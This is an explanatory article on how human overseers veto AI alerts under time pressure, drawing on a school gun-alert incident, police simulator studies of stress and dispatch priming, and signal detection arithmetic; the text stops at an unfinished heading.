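# Training human overseers to veto AI recommendations under time pressure

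## What a split-second veto is and how it is measured

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, can accept or reject what the system recommends or is about to do. A veto is a rejection made before the recommendation or action takes effect. Some overseers have hours to decide, but others have only seconds, like a soldier who sees a target label on a screen or a police officer who answers a gun alert. Both receive a threat assessment, a judgement by a person or a machine that someone or something is or is not dangerous. Programmers face a milder version of the same demand when they work with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands. A permission prompt asks them to approve or reject one pending action. Governments have begun to call for trained overseers. They want training to make people reject more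 of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones, but it is less clear that training can do this.

### A gun alert in Maryland

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a camera system reported a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student in the picture, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home from football practice. The system's software, from Omnilert, searches ordinary security camera footage for objects that look like firearms.

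According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon". The students sued in November 2026. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, their complaint alleges that officers came with guns drawn, ordered four teenagers onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

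A veto has four steps: the overseer notices the recommendation, checks it against their own evidence, decides, and puts the decision into effect. The three reviewers completed the first three within two minutes. The fourth failed because not everyone who had the alert noticed the cancellation. The Banner reported, from the findings of the state's inspector general for education, that fifteen people had received the alert. The principal had opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which the inspector general thought could hide the cancellation message. The officers who drove to the school then had much less time to make their own decision, and by then the machine's alert had become a human report of an armed person.

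*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes monitoring (what the overseer knows about the system, its outputs and the available remedies) from intervention (the power and the means to stop or change what the system does). Monitoring can fail because of a poor interface, too little viewing time, or the overseer's own attention, motivation or training. At Kenwood, being better at spotting guns would have changed little, since the reviewers had already read the picture correctly, but training in the procedure might have helped. School officials told the inspector general that principals had received in-person training on the system, but could not produce attendance logs.

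### Use-of-force simulators

Because no one can repeatedly send armed officers to real teenagers and count the officers' mistakes, the nearest substitute is the use-of-force simulator. In this video, virtual-reality or live role-play set-up, trainees decide whether to use force and receive a score. The simulator mainly counts lethal force errors: shooting someone who poses no lethal threat, or failing to shoot someone who does.

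The simplest version needs only a computer and two keys. In the first-person shooter task, a photograph of a street or park appears, then a person in it who holds either a gun or something harmless, and the participant presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* used a typical form, in which participants saw one to four empty scenes, each for half a second to a second, then a man holding a pistol or revolver, or a can, camera, phone or wallet. They did 100 scored trials, half of them with armed men, and had 630 milliseconds to answer each one. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* notes that with a 630-millisecond deadline, racial bias tends to show up as errors, with more shots at unarmed Black men than at unarmed white men, while with 850 milliseconds it tends to show up in response times instead.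 A score that left out speed could therefore miss a bias that a tighter deadline would expose.

Police academies use simulators that project filmed encounters onto a large screen. Those in *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* had a screen 18 feet wide and 10 feet high at the end of a small range, and real Glock pistols converted to emit infrared light. A sensor recorded where each shot landed and how long after the threat became visible it was fired. The 60 encounters lasted one to three minutes each, and 35% of them did not call for deadly force. Virtual reality instead places the trainee inside the scene. *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives* surveys research on this kind of training, much of which measures heart rate, mental effort and perceived stress. These measures are useful, but they do not show whether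 the trainee made the right decision.

Live role-play replaces the screen with a person. In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses on Police Recruits’ Shooting*, recruits walked down a 20-metre hallway, opened the last door and fired six soap cartridges at a human target about five metres away. Every recruit had to shoot, so the exercise tested marksmanship under stress but not the judgement of whether to shoot. In *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?*, police cadets faced filmed scenarios with live ammunition. Live rounds made even confident shooters visibly tense but can't be used against a human opponent, and the study recommends a mix of the two methods.

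Fidelity is how closely a set-up resembles the real task. As the examples show, a simulator can be realistic in its appearance, the bodily stress it causes or the decisions it demands, but unrealistic in the other respects, so the term needs a qualifier. Pressure training, in which people practise a skill while made anxious, for example by an opponent who shoots back, aims for fidelity of stress. All such training depends on transfer, which means that a trained skill carries over to a different task or setting.

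*The Effectiveness of Use of Force Simulation Training*, a review by Bennell and Jones for the Canadian government, compares simulators with the older shooting range. Range practice teaches people to hit targets. In simulators, they apply that skill under stress and choose among several kinds of force. They also get far more attempts than real duty would allow, and can make mistakes that would kill someone on the street. By 2003, at least 13,000 Canadian officers a year trained on simulators.

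Experiments on police use of force are useful for studying vetoes because the evidence is ambiguous, time is short, both possible mistakes are serious, and the experimenter knows the right answer. The participants are often people who make such decisions professionally. However, the trainee usually judges a person directly, whereas an overseer judges a machine's claim about a person. The studies can also be small. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) found 15 eye-tracking studies of such decisions, the smallest with seven participants.

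### Right and wrong vetoes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Their names below follow *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | correct adherence | detrimental override |
| Recommendation is wrong | detrimental adherence | corrective override |

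Their own experiment shows why all four need counting. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source alone. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time either way. They became no better at spotting its errors. Obeying an adviser that is usually right raises the number of correct answers, so people can score higher on accuracy by no longer checking the advice.

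*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by adopting a definition of the ideal as the ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter scheme that also records what people thought before they saw the advice. It counts them as over-reliant only if they started with the right answer and then switched to the machine's wrong one. This gives better evidence of the machine's influence, but it doesn't work when overseers first learn of a threat from the alert itself, because they have no earlier answer to record. For split-second vetoes, the four cells of the table are therefore usually the best record available.

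Overseers show automation bias when they give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, the lower left cell of the table. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. It has no cell because there was nothing to accept or veto. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing the people on board. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew rejected the identification.

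Complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. The review also said that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that holds without exception, training overseers is largely a waste of effort. But the claim dates from 2010, and a course that halved the errors would still be worth having even if it could not prevent them all.

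All these definitions contain the word "warrants" or something like it, which makes them harder to apply than they look. A person who follows one false alert has made a commission error but may not be biased, because following some false alerts can be a sensible way to avoid missing real ones. To show bias, a researcher needs a comparison, such as the same advice from a human analyst, which Kahn and colleagues used in their experiment.

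### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. It separates sensitivity from the decision threshold, whereas an accuracy score mixes the two. Sensitivity is how well someone tells threats from non-threats, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The decision threshold is how much evidence that person requires before treating a case as a threat.

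Two proportions go into the calculation. H, the hit rate, is the share of real threats that the person treats as threats; the remainder are misses, real threats that go unreported. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that the person treats as threats. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

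d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where d' is sensitivity and c is the threshold. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* applies both formulas to a shooting task, and *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* uses the same c to compare police officers with civilians.

We can picture harmless cases and real threats as two overlapping bell curves of equal width on a scale from "looks harmless" to "looks dangerous", with the threats on the right. The distance between the peaks is d'. The person treats everything to the right of some point on the scale as a threat, and c is the position of that point relative to the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0, the person misses threats and raises false alarms at equal rates. A negative c means the person needs less evidence to treat a case as a threat.

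An overseer who passes 95% of true gun alerts and vetoes 60% of false ones has an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.40, so d' = 1.64 − (−0.25), or about 1.90, and c is about −0.70. If a course raises the vetoes of false alerts from 60% to 83%, the overseer may only have become more cautious. With d' still at 1.90, moving the threshold c to zero produces the same improvement, but the share of true alerts passed drops from 95% to 83%. To veto 83% of false alerts and still pass 95% of true ones, the overseer would need a d' of about 2.59. A training trial that reports only the veto rate for false alerts cannot show whether overseers became better at telling true alerts from false ones or just more cautious.

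Thresholds can move without any change in what a person or machine can see. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much the accompanying text boasted of careful checking. The models caught nearly every error throughout, but as the boasts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. An overseer can therefore catch nearly every error and still be useless because it rejects almost all correct recommendations too. The figures are little guide to how police officers behave, since these overseers were machines and the evidence needed to disprove an error was always on the screen. In people, stress is one suspected cause of such shifts, since it may raise officers' expectation of a threat.

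Chen and colleagues also define a hit differently, which matters when comparing studies. They count rejecting an error as a hit, so a negative c means someone is quick to veto. In a shooting task, a hit is a shot at an armed person, so a negative c means someone is quick to shoot.

Small samples cause a further problem because a trainee may never shoot an unarmed person, which makes F zero and z(F) infinite. The study of mass violence therefore sets a minimum false alarm rate of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless trials. With 50 harmless photographs, the minimum is about 2%. A trainee who made no mistakes in ten harmless video scenarios would get a false alarm rate of 9%, which greater skill could not lower. The expensive, realistic simulators have the fewest trials, so their measurements are the least precise. In the mass violence study, d' and c were also strongly related, although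 the theory treats them as separate, so the analysis had to control for each when examining the other.

### Why most alerts can be false

Neither formula includes the base rate, which is the share of all cases that involve a real threat, or a wrong recommendation. The base rate matters a great deal to an overseer who has to decide what a single alert means.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people, and 1 person in 100 is armed. Out of 10,000 people, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 who are armed and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are correct. The detector is good (its d' is 2.9), but most of its alerts are false because unarmed people far outnumber armed people.

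If the overseer from the last example reviews this detector's alerts, on average 85.5 of the 90 true alerts and 198 of the 495 false ones reach the police. About 30% of the alerts that reach the police are now true, twice the earlier share, and 297 people are spared a visit from armed officers. However, the overseer also vetoes the alerts for 4 or 5 people who are armed. These are in addition to the 10 armed people whom the detector never flagged, and whom no veto can recover.

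The more cautious overseer, with the same sensitivity and a threshold of zero, would raise the share of true alerts to 47% but wrongly veto the alerts for 15 armed people. The overseer with a d' of 2.59 would raise the share to 50% and wrongly veto no more than the original 4 or 5.

The overseer's rates in this example apply to alerts, and a simulator may not measure them. Harmless people who set off a gun detector look armed, at least to a camera, so they are presumably harder to clear than a random passer-by. The proportion of real threats also differs. Half the men in the photograph task carried guns and about two thirds of the filmed encounters called for deadly force, while only 15% of the alerts in this example are true. Someone who has practised on those tasks could come to expect a gun.

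The real figures from Baltimore County are even lower. Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's own monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools over two years required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects needed an officer. The students' lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives, which is an overstatement because some of the alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a second look. The lawsuit also says that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. That score alone does not establish that nine in ten such images show a firearm, because the true share depends on how many guns pass the cameras.

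### When to act on an alert

How sure should an overseer be before letting an alert through? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a real threat, once the overseer has taken account of the alert and of everything else in view. Let A be the cost of wrongly acting, when there is no threat, and B the cost of wrongly holding back, when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of holding back is p × B. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

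p > A / (A + B)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the overseer should act above 50%. If holding back wrongly is nine times worse, 10% is enough.

The value of A depends on what "acting" means. Asking a member of staff to walk over and look does little harm. If that harm is a twentieth of the harm from a missed gun, the bar is 1/21, or about 5%, and even an unreviewed alert that is 15% likely to be true clears it. Sending officers with drawn guns puts people at risk of being shot. If that is half as bad as a missed gun, the bar is 33%, and even a reviewed alert fails it if it is only 30% likely to be true. The same alert can therefore justify a look but not drawn guns, and an overseer who can only pass or cancel it cannot express that difference.

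The rule also determines the best threshold. On the bell-curve picture, the best c is the natural logarithm of (A/B) × (false alerts/true alerts), divided by d'. For the example overseer, a threshold of −0.70 is best only if a missed gun is about twenty times as bad as a false response. If it is only twice as bad, the best threshold is about +0.53, where the overseer would veto 93% of false alerts but also a third of the true ones. Many people will object to vetoing that many true alerts. They may well be right, but their objection implies that a missed gun is much more than twice as bad as a false response, and they should expect more false alarms as a result. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, which a simulator cannot do, before anyone can say whether a trainee's threshold is too high or too low.

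### Rules that call for trained overseers

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text from 2023, by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on training, under which states should ensure that personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

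The European Union's AI Act is binding but does not cover systems built solely for military use. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include some police tools, to design them so that a person can oversee them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, under this article, the overseer should keep in mind that people can come to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their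 own safety rules.

These texts don't specify what the training should contain, and none of them sets a hit rate or a false alarm rate that an overseer must reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is more specific and recommends training that deliberately includes cases where the machine being supervised is known to be wrong. This practice is called failure exposure.

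## Simulator experiments on stress

An overseer who has learned to reject false alerts in a quiet classroom may have to reject them while frightened. Psychologists have studied how fear affects such fast decisions mostly by testing police officers and soldiers in use-of-force simulators. In some experiments, frightened officers shot more unarmed people. In others, fear had no measurable effect on whom they shot, and in a few it seems to have helped.

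### Arousal and attention

*A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the body reacts to stress. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort, releases adrenaline. The heart speeds up, breathing quickens and more blood flows to the large muscles. Meanwhile, the parasympathetic nervous system, which normally restrains this reaction, becomes less active. All of this starts without conscious thought. The stress hormone cortisol is slower. It typically peaks 30 to 60 minutes after a stressful event (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*), so the peak comes much too late to affect a decision made in the first second.

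Attention also seems to narrow. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of 157 officers who had been in a shooting within the previous few weeks. In the survey, 79% remembered tunnel vision, 84% remembered sounds becoming fainter, and 74% said they had acted on automatic pilot. Such memories may be a poor guide to performance. When Baldwin and colleagues put similar questions to officers straight after a simulated shooting, the answers were unrelated to the officers' heart measurements or their performance.

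Attentional control theory, which Eysenck and colleagues published in 2007, explains why fear might harm a decision. In goal-directed attention, people look for what their task requires, such as a suspect's hands. In stimulus-driven attention, their attention goes to whatever stands out, such as a shout or a sudden movement. Anxiety shifts the balance toward the second kind, and threatening things gain the most attention. Because attention is limited, less remains for the rest of the task, including stopping a response that has already begun.

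On this account, fear resembles cognitive load, the amount a person has to attend to or keep in mind at once. Cantelon and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who expected an electric shock became worse at remembering locations, whether the memory task was easy or hard. An officer who must watch two people, talk to one of them and answer a radio should therefore make more errors, even without much fear. The main experiments below varied fear but not the number of tasks, so they cannot show how much load alone adds to wrongful shootings.

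### Sensitivity, threshold and aim

Performance can decline under stress in several ways. Lower sensitivity makes an officer shoot more unarmed people and fewer armed ones, while a lower threshold for shooting makes the officer shoot more of both. If stress affects only the officer's aim, the officer may correctly decide to shoot but miss.

Poor aim is the easiest of these effects to demonstrate. *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), a pilot study, found that seven officers acted faster and shot less accurately when an opponent occasionally fired soap cartridges at them. Li and Cui add that these officers blinked three times as often, so their eyes were shut for 2.6% of the exercise instead of 0.65%. Baldwin and colleagues report average hit rates of 14% to 38% in real shootings, compared with almost 90% in yearly tests on the range. Stress is presumably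 one reason, though real opponents also move. But vetoing an alert doesn't involve shooting, so this large part of the research has little to do with vetoes.

Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans make a similar division in their review *Anxiety and performance*, arguing that anxiety can act on attention, interpretation or physical execution. Someone whose attention is elsewhere misses evidence, which lowers sensitivity. Someone who interprets an unclear object as a weapon has in effect lowered the threshold. The match is rough, but it suggests that eye movements could help distinguish the two effects, because a change in attention should alter them and a change in interpretation alone need not.

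### A device that shoots back

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested this in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* with 36 officers who had an average of 15 years' service. The study of cadets with live ammunition is a separate work with the same main title.

According to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment, officers armed with a pistol that fired blanks and a laser beam stood five metres from a life-size video. In the video, a suspect appeared suddenly from behind an object, then either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer did 48 trials in a high-anxiety condition and 48 in a low-anxiety condition. In the high-anxiety condition, an air-powered cannon fired plastic pellets at the officer's legs when the suspect was armed, hitting each officer five to seven times. In the low-anxiety condition, the cannon was still there, but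 the officers knew it was off. Both Tactical Science and Li and Cui give the main results.

| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | 11.81% | 18.29% |
| Shot accuracy | 83.71% | 78.14% |
| Time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |

Wrongful shootings rose by about 55%, which is less than the near doubling that Li and Cui describe. If half the trials showed surrendering suspects, the average officer shot about three of the 24 with the cannon off and between four and five with it on. A later study by the same group found almost the same gap, with rates of 9.74% under low threat and 16.51% under high threat.

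Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxiety had biased officers towards shooting by lowering their threshold. The error rates alone can't establish this. Suppose officers shot 98% of armed suspects with the cannon off. If only their threshold changed, the extra wrongful shots should come with a rise to 99% of armed suspects shot. If the figure stayed at 98%, their sensitivity (d') also fell, from about 3.24 to 2.96. It is hardly possible to distinguish 98% from 99% in an experiment of this size.

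The timing is better evidence. Officers shot surrendering suspects after about 380 milliseconds, 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than they correctly shot armed ones. They apparently fired before taking into account what was in the suspect's hands. Officers also fired these hasty shots with the cannon off, so anxiety made an existing kind of error more common. Many officers said afterwards that with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

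Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers. Anxiety made no significant difference to where they looked before a suspect appeared, how soon they looked at the suspect, or how long they looked at one who surrendered. When anxious, they looked at armed suspects for slightly less time before correctly shooting them (372 milliseconds instead of 394), which would be expected if they fired sooner. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues inferred that anxious officers saw the same things but acted more on what they expected to see.

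That reading is reasonable, but 20 people are too few to rule out small changes in gaze, and suspects who jump out leave little time to choose where to look. Where officers look does matter in other settings. Li and Cui describe a Canadian comparison in which novice officers glanced at their own weapon late in the trial 84% of the time. When the suspect was holding a phone, novices shot in 61.5% of cases and elite officers in 18.2%.

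*Effects of threat on police officers shooting behavior* also supports the threshold explanation. A suspect approached with either a plastic knife or a more frightening electrical one, and officers either fired or said when they would fire. They also judged how far away the suspect was. The electrical knife made them fire earlier but did not change their judgements of distance, so they were apparently willing to shoot when the suspect was farther away. It had this effect only when officers actually fired, not when they said when they would fire, which matters for an overseer who speaks or presses a button.

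### Fear or incentives

The cannon frightened officers, but it also changed the consequences of their mistakes. It fired when a suspect was armed, so officers who hesitated could be hurt, but they suffered no pain for shooting a surrendering suspect. When missing a threat has worse consequences, it makes sense even for a calm person to shoot on weaker evidence. Cantelon and colleagues describe similar reasoning in another simulator, which used electric shocks. Many participants admitted that they shot every target because they thought it gave them a better chance of not being "shot".

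In Cantelon and colleagues' own experiment for the US Army, 79 male soldiers learned the camouflage patterns of a friendly and an enemy force. In virtual reality, figures wearing one of the patterns then walked towards them, and they decided whether to shoot. A belt gave them an electric shock after every error in one session, whether they had shot a friend or let an enemy pass, and only vibrated in the other. Each session had 15 decisions.

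The threat of a shock had no significant effect on sensitivity or threshold. Average sensitivity was, if anything, higher with the shocks (a d' of 1.4 against 1.1). The soldiers fired sooner and felt less sure of their decisions (an average confidence of 3.3 out of 5 instead of 3.8). The lack of a significant change in threshold fits the idea that the cannon moved officers' thresholds by making one error more painful than the other, but it is weak evidence because the soldiers were hardly stressed. They chose the strength of the shock themselves, within limits, and reported no more anxiety with it than with the vibration. Their heart rate was about 90 beats a minute instead of 83. Cantelon and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the threat of shocks for errors did make people shoot more friendly targets.

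Unclear images increased mistaken shootings more than the shocks did. The experimenters blended the two camouflage patterns, so some figures wore a mixture of 65% one pattern and 35% the other. With shocks, soldiers fired at 12% of clearly dressed friends and 27% of unclear ones. With vibration, they fired at 11% and 29%. Sensitivity was lower for the unclear figures, as expected, but the threshold for shooting also dropped, so soldiers leaned towards shooting when they could not tell friend from foe. They did this whether an error brought a shock or only a vibration, so a calm reviewer looking at a blurred image may have the same tendency.

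### A live scenario in Canada

Baldwin and colleagues sent 122 serving Canadian officers, one at a time, into a staged flat with two actors. One played a drunk man who sat at a table, held a knife to his own throat and threatened suicide. After a while he threw the knife down, then pulled out a gun and fired. After the officer shot him, the other actor, playing a bystander, pointed a phone at the officer and said he was recording. The officers wore belts that would give them a strong electric shock if a shot hit them. During the dangerous part of the scenario, their heart rates peaked at an average of 150 beats a minute, twice the resting rate.

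Thirty-four officers (27.9%) made at least one lethal force error. Fourteen shot the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife, and 25, including five of those 14, shot the bystander with the phone.

Baldwin and colleagues measured stress with an index of sympathetic activity calculated from the timing of heartbeats. Among officers with the same training and length of service, each additional point on the index was associated with 25% higher odds of shooting the suicidal man. A difference of one standard deviation, or 4.7 points, corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.8, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 5.8. The index had no detectable relation to whether officers shot the bystander.

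None of this establishes that stress caused the shootings. The researchers measured arousal from the moment the knife came into play until the officer took hold of the man, about three minutes on average. That period includes the shooting, which could have raised the officer's arousal. Believing that the man was about to attack could also have made an officer both more aroused and more likely to fire. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no calm version of the scenario for comparison. Fourteen shootings is also a small number from which to estimate the separate effects of stress, training and experience.

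Shooting the bystander is closer to approving a false gun alert, since the officer mistook a harmless object for a weapon. In the other error the knife was real, and the officer misjudged what it justified. So arousal was not linked to the error that most resembles an overseer's. This doesn't show that stress was harmless, because all the officers had just been in a gunfight. Perhaps even the calmest of them expected another attack, and the differences in arousal between them no longer mattered.

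Average overall scores rose from about 50% among the least trained officers to 74% among tactical officers, but each step up an eight-level scale of training was associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the suicidal man, and each extra year of service with 12% higher odds. Baldwin and colleagues suspect that some courses teach officers to go straight from seeing a weapon to using lethal force. The 37% figure could easily be due to chance, since the lower end of its confidence interval is close to no effect. Still, an overseer could similarly learn to assume that an alert means there is a gun.

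### When arousal does no harm or helps

The Yerkes–Dodson law holds that performance on difficult tasks improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. It originally described mice learning to tell things apart, and *Acute psychological stress does not influence joint position reproduction performance* warns that people may have applied it too broadly. The police findings don't fit a single curve. In the Canadian scenario, for example, the index of sympathetic activity predicted performance, but heart rate did not.

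Fear sometimes improves self-restraint. Cantelon and colleagues cite several experiments in which people had to respond to most signals but hold back when a rare one appeared. Participants who might receive a shock at any moment, whatever they did, held back more successfully than those who faced no shocks. An officer needs the same ability to avoid shooting someone who is holding a phone, though the signals in these experiments were much easier to tell apart. Baldwin and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Akinola and Mendes, in which stress-induced cortisol was associated with better threat-related decisions among police officers.

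Other officers perform well because the danger barely frightens them. In a Dutch study that Li and Cui review, ordinary officers became more anxious when an opponent could shoot back. Members of arrest teams hardly did, and their accuracy stayed at about 81%. Their experience may have protected them, or the police may have selected calm people for the teams.

An American study of 44 officers, also in Li and Cui's review, is more informative because everyone was highly aroused. Heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute when an armed attacker appeared. Officers who scanned the scene with fewer, longer eye movements returned fire 85.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, although heart rates rose about equally in both groups. But recognising and firing back at a real threat doesn't show whether officers would have held fire at a harmless person.

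Whether people think they can cope may explain some of these differences. *Understanding Police Performance Under Stress* (Kelley, Siegel and Wormwood, 2019) distinguishes a challenge state, in which people feel able to meet the demands on them, from a threat state, in which they feel unable to. Blood circulates more efficiently in the challenge state. *An Integrative Framework of Stress, Attention, and Visuomotor Performance* (Vine, Moore and Wilson, 2016) connects this distinction with attentional control theory, arguing that people who feel unable to cope become anxious and that the anxiety disrupts their attention. Two officers with the same heart rate could therefore behave quite differently.

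Beliefs about the suspect can also matter. Li and Cui describe a virtual-reality study of 49 police trainees that measured belief in racial essentialism, the idea that races differ by nature. Under high stress, trainees who held this belief strongly looked longer at Black suspects, and longer looks were associated with more wrongful shootings and lower sensitivity. Trainees with weaker beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Averaging across all trainees could have hidden both effects.

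### What this implies for a veto

None of these experiments tested advice from a machine, so applying them to AI oversight requires inference. If stress lowers the threshold for seeing a threat, it should make a machine's false alarm harder to reject. The alert may also add to the problem by leading the overseer to expect a gun, since the officers who faced the cannon seem to have fired at suspects because they expected one.

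A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the cannon changed only the officers' thresholds, it moved them by about 0.28 on the scale that measures c. With the same shift, the overseer in the earlier example, who passes 95% of true gun alerts and 40% of false ones, would pass about 97% and 51%. Out of 90 true and 495 false alerts, about two more true alerts and 55 more false ones would reach the police.

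The shift could well be smaller for someone at a desk. A school safety official who checks a camera image is in no danger of being shot, and the frightening knife had no effect on officers who only had to say when they would fire. For such overseers, incentives may matter more than fear. If an employer would punish them for missing a gun but not for sending armed police to a harmless teenager, they have the same reason to lower their thresholds as the officers who faced the cannon, and practice at staying calm would not remove it.

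A veto may be harder than holding fire in that an overseer often has to act to stop a false alert, such as by cancelling it and telling others. An officer in a simulator can avoid a wrongful shooting by doing nothing. *Differential Effects of Physiological Arousal Following Acute Stress on Police Officer Performance* (Arble, Daugherty and Arnetz, 2019) cites earlier research suggesting that stress can impair communication while leaving well-rehearsed tactics intact. An overseer under stress might therefore recognise a false alert and still fail to stop the response to it.

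## Simulator experiments on false information from dispatchers

Before police officers arrive at a call, a dispatcher has usually told them by radio where to go and what the caller reported. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) estimates from the Guardian's database of American police shootings that officers had dispatch information in 64% of cases and had heard whether the person was armed in 55%.

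A dispatcher's report is the closest human counterpart to a machine alert, because the officer receives a threat assessment before seeing anything and has no time to question its source.

### Taylor's experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver and a former police officer, tested what happens when such a report is false. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019) describes a randomized experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. The officers came from 18 agencies and averaged 11 years' experience, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

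Each officer stood alone in front of a blank screen with a laser pistol and heard a call about a possible trespasser, an unfamiliar white man peering into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. The rest then heard an update. Half of them were told that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. The screen then showed a man of that description with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled out either a phone, which he pointed at the officer as if to film, or a handgun.

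| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone | z |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a gun | 62% | 0.31 |
| None | 28% | −0.58 |
| Talking on a phone | 6% | −1.55 |

The highest and lowest rates are about 1.86 units apart on the z scale. The false report of a gun accounts for 0.89 of that gap and the true report of a phone for 0.97, so the accurate report lowered the man's risk of being shot about as much as the false one raised it. The pellet cannon raised wrongful shootings by about 0.28 on the same scale. The two tasks differed in many ways, but the dispatcher's report seems to have had a larger effect than the prospect of pain.

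Each officer made a single decision, and about 50 officers in each row of the table saw the phone. Two smaller studies did not find the same effect. Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, tested 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement, and found no significant effect of a dispatch message on their responses. Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, found that students who expected a threat were no more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect. Both samples were small and included many people without police training, so they are weak evidence against Taylor's result, but 62% is not an established rate for false gun reports in general.

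### Threshold or sensitivity?

The table contains only false alarm rates, which aren't enough to tell whether the reports changed the officers' threshold or their sensitivity. The hit rates don't help, because every officer who saw the handgun shot the man, whatever the dispatcher had said, and d' can't be calculated from hit rates of 100%.

If the two groups differed only in threshold, and officers who expected a phone would shoot 97% of armed men in the long run, then officers who expected a gun would shoot about 99.99%. If the groups differed only in sensitivity, the two rates could be reversed. The experiment was too small to tell these cases apart, because 50 officers who each had a 97% chance of shooting an armed man would all shoot about one time in five.

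Taylor informally observed that officers who had heard about a phone shot much later when the man produced a gun. This suggests that hearing about a phone raised their threshold, so they needed more evidence before firing.

Shifting the threshold in response to a report can be reasonable, because a report of a gun makes a gun more likely. If the officers' d' was 3, then under the rule for the best threshold, a shift of 0.89 would be correct for a report that multiplied the odds of a gun by about 14. Nobody had told the officers how often such reports are true, so they could not have known whether this one deserved that much weight.

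### The diffusion model

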